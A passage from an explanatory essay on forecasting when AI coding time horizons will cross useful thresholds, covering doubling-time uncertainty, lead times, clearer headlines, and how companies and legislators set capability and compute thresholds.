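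A steady change in the doubling time hardly matters over a few doublings, but it matters a great deal over many. A horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, is 9.5 doublings away. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take 34 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 23 months, and if each took 10% more, 53 months. A METR researcher gives an example from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which changing how much harder or easier each doubling gets can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. A forecast of the next two or three doublings is therefore much more reliable than a forecast of the next ten.

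The table also shows how hard it is to catch a forecast being wrong early. The six-month readings run from 49 to 90 hours, which is less than a factor of two, so one measurement in May 2027 couldn't tell any of these scenarios apart. After a year the gap is wider. The fast pace predicts 272 hours and the slow pace 89. Allowing for an error of two in either direction, the director could write:

- If METR has found no public model above 136 hours by late November 2027, the 3.6-month pace was wrong.
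- If it has found one above 177 hours, a steady seven-month pace was wrong.

A result between the two would not rule out either. She should also decide in advance what to do if there is no result, because METR doesn't test every model. In May 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR has changed its set of tasks before, and if it does so again, she will need to restate her forecast for the new set.

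### What a month-long horizon would mean

A METR researcher calls it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of AI time horizons of months or years. Nobody has defined the set of month-long tasks well enough, so different reasonable choices of task could give quite different trends. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. He asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who gets normal feedback from a manager, or only someone who gets none. METR couldn't answer this because none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a human.

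METR's human times fit the director's case a little better than most, because they describe somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and she is thinking of replacing freelancers. They would fit less well for a programmer who has worked on the same product for six years.

Cotra raises a different doubt. The practical threshold could be nearer if large software projects are mostly collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, but a month-long project splits naturally into pieces, and splitting it may even help. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might then be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into clean pieces might itself take two months.

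At the fast pace, the 50% horizon would reach 80 hours in under six months. But "consistently" implies a much higher success rate, which would take longer to reach. Month-long projects also involve decisions whose results are slow to appear, and Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes time to confirm.

For these reasons, the 167-hour date is a good time for the director to review her plans, but not to let the contractors go.

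### Starting before the threshold

Lead time is how long it takes to get ready after deciding to. Suppose the company needs 12 months to write automatic tests for its older products and teach its engineers to supervise agents. If it waits for the crossing, it will be a year late. The level at which to start is

starting level = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in 12 months, growing about tenfold. The company should therefore start when the horizon is about 17 hours, a tenth of the threshold. AI would still fail almost every month-long project then, so anyone judging by present results would see no reason to hurry.

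The best models are already past 17 hours. On the fast trend, the company should have started about two and a half months before November 2026. On the seven-month trend, the right level is 51 hours, and the company could wait another six months. The data are consistent with both trends, so the director has to compare the consequences of starting too late with those of starting too early.

| | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
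|---|---|---|
| Start now | ready 2.5 months late | ready 6 months early |
| Wait until the horizon is 51 hours | ready 6 months late | ready on time |

Tests for old products are useful whether or not AI ever does month-long projects, so she loses little by preparing early. A company that would have to break a long lease to prepare might reasonably wait.

The rule works for falling costs too. If AI's cost falls tenfold a year and preparation takes a year, preparation should start when AI costs ten times the crossing point. In the earlier example of a $200 job with $50 of checking, the AI's own cost has to fall to $150, so the company should start preparing when it is $1,500, even though a person is still clearly cheaper.

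People made this mistake with hospitals. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a data scientist writing anonymously as Felix on Tim Ferriss's blog described an imaginary city, Springfield, with 5,000 hospital beds. Infections double every five days. A fifth of infected people need a bed ten days after infection and stay for 12 days. The mayor orders a quarantine when 80% of the beds are full. New infections start falling the next day, but the number of patients keeps rising for two weeks and peaks at about 22,000.

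Felix concluded that the mayor would have to act when the hospitals were 3% full. His assumptions were at the high end, as he said, and the figure is also low because his example begins with 1,000 new cases on the first day and nobody yet in hospital. If the outbreak had already been growing at that rate for weeks, and later shrank as fast as it had grown, the number of patients would peak at about five and a half times the number on the day of the quarantine. The mayor could then wait until the beds were about 18% full, but he would still have to shut down the city while more than four-fifths of them were empty.

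### Headlines and captions, rewritten

The "poor" versions below are invented, though the first is modeled on Coast FM's sentence about AI getting "twice as good". The cost examples use the $2,000 job described earlier.

| | Poor | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, capability | AI is getting twice as good every seven months | AI could do half of month-long coding projects by late 2027, or by mid-2028 if progress slows |
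| Caption, capability | AI's abilities are soaring (logarithmic scale) | Length of coding task, in skilled-human hours, that the best public models complete half the time. Each gridline is double the one below. The latest point, 27 hours, could really be half or twice that. The dashed line is one working month. The small chart shows the same data on an ordinary axis. |
| Headline, cost | Cost of AI falls 90% in a year | AI does this job for $2,050 and a person for $200, but AI could be cheaper in 12 to 19 months |
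| Caption, cost | AI prices are falling tenfold a year | Full cost of one finished job. The AI's part, including failed attempts, falls tenfold a year. The $50 for a person to check the result does not. |

Giving a date instead of a rate is the change with the best evidence, because Schonger and Sele's students judged dates much better than case numbers. The word "coding" is there because time horizons for some other kinds of work, such as operating a computer by sight, are far shorter. "Half of month-long projects" replaces "twice as good" because METR found that the length of the tasks was doubling.

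The labelled gridlines in the capability caption are for readers who would misjudge points between widely spaced marks, as many of the Lithuanian students did. The small ordinary chart follows Ryan and Evers's advice to show both kinds of axis. The caption marks the threshold with a line but plots the hours themselves, because a row of ticks and crosses can make a gradual change look sudden, as the lake chart did.

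The headline "Falls 90%" gives the rate at which the cost is changing but not the current cost, and people tend to judge by whichever of the two they see. It also omits what is being priced, and published rates of decline depend heavily on that. The better headline gives both prices and a range of dates, based on falls of between 5- and 13-fold a year. Its caption lists the cost of checking separately so that readers don't apply the 90% to the total cost.

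Nobody has tested these rewrites on readers, and most of the findings behind them come from studies of epidemics. The rewrites are also longer, so if an editor will accept only one change, it should be the date.

### Drama and false precision

People usually underestimate exponential growth, but exaggeration does not correct the error. Coast FM wrote that METR's latest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked", which gives readers no date to plan around. METR's chart is also influential. Nguyen and Fithian write that it has presumably convinced many people of AI's future investment returns, and that it helped start the campaign to slow AI development that reached the front pages in the summer of 2026.

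Exact dates can mislead as badly, because they look careful. In early 2026 the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a "local doubling time" of 49 days from just two models: GPT-5.2, with a horizon of 394 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 56 days later, with a horizon of 870 minutes. It then used an accelerating curve to forecast that models would reach a 60-hour milestone in July 2026. In November the best public models were at 27 hours.

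The arithmetic was right, but METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in early March, and within days Cotra was giving the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours instead of 14.5. The same calculation then gives a doubling time of 64 days. The bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, implies no growth between the two models, and the top, 66 hours, implies a doubling time of 17 days. Two models can't establish a trend when the second one's score is this uncertain.

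A forecaster can work out how precise a date her data allow. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 21% a month, so she can name a month only if she knows the present value to within about 21%. METR's figures are accurate only to within a factor of two, which can move the date by up to 3.6 months either way. The formula gives September 2027, but that is too exact for a headline. "Late 2027" is about right, if she also gives the doubling time.

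A forecaster should keep her old forecasts where people can see them. The seven-month doubling trend that METR published in March 2025 put the 167-hour crossing at about 2030, according to a METR researcher. The same pace from today's 27 hours gives mid-2028, because growth since the trend was published has been faster than it predicted. Seeing both dates gives readers some idea of how far the next forecast might move.

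### Thresholds set by companies and governments

AI companies and legislators choose thresholds for everybody, and they run into the same problems of definition, measurement and lead time that the director did when she chose one for herself.

Some companies have published safety frameworks that say in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies specify which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company might test for this by asking novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and measuring how much more often those with the model succeed. This kind of threshold is useful because it is tied to a consequence, but it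 is slow and expensive to measure, and a company can test for it only once it has the model.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the pace of AI research itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company reaches it when AI helps it make in one year the progress that would otherwise have taken two. Because the threshold is on a rate of change, a crossing can be measured only after some time has passed. By the time a benchmark trend bends, the research that caused the change is finished. In the filings for its stock market listing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

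The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that the company either observes or expects. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the document describing its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

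Acting on an expectation is right when preparation takes time. But in the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Without those details, outsiders can't name an observation that would show the forecast is wrong.

A precise threshold means little when the measurement is imprecise. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. METR later estimated about two, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, and a measurement this imprecise could not distinguish 1.97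 from 2. If acting late would be worse than acting early, a company in that position could agree in advance to act at the lower end of the interval.

Legislators have mostly preferred to set thresholds on training compute, which is easier to measure than a model's capabilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25. A company knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts, so a compute threshold gives some warning, unlike a test of the finished model.

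The number of operations used in training is only a stand-in for ability, and the link between the two is weakening. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries that it undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips.

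The disclosure uses the word "most", so Anthropic's largest models may well be above the line, as a reply to backslashN suggests. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under the California act. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the models below the line, including some that were among the best in the world when they came out.

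Kaplan was answering a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike the legal triggers, this ties the threshold to the preparation that has to be finished first. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that a limit on loss alone would miss whatever a company added through reinforcement learning, where much of the progress since 2024 has come from.

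As methods improve, a fixed limit on computing also lets more capable models through. If the operations needed to reach a given ability fall threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations this year could be matched with 10^25 in a little over two years. To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to lower the limit tenfold about every two years, or give it an expiry date.
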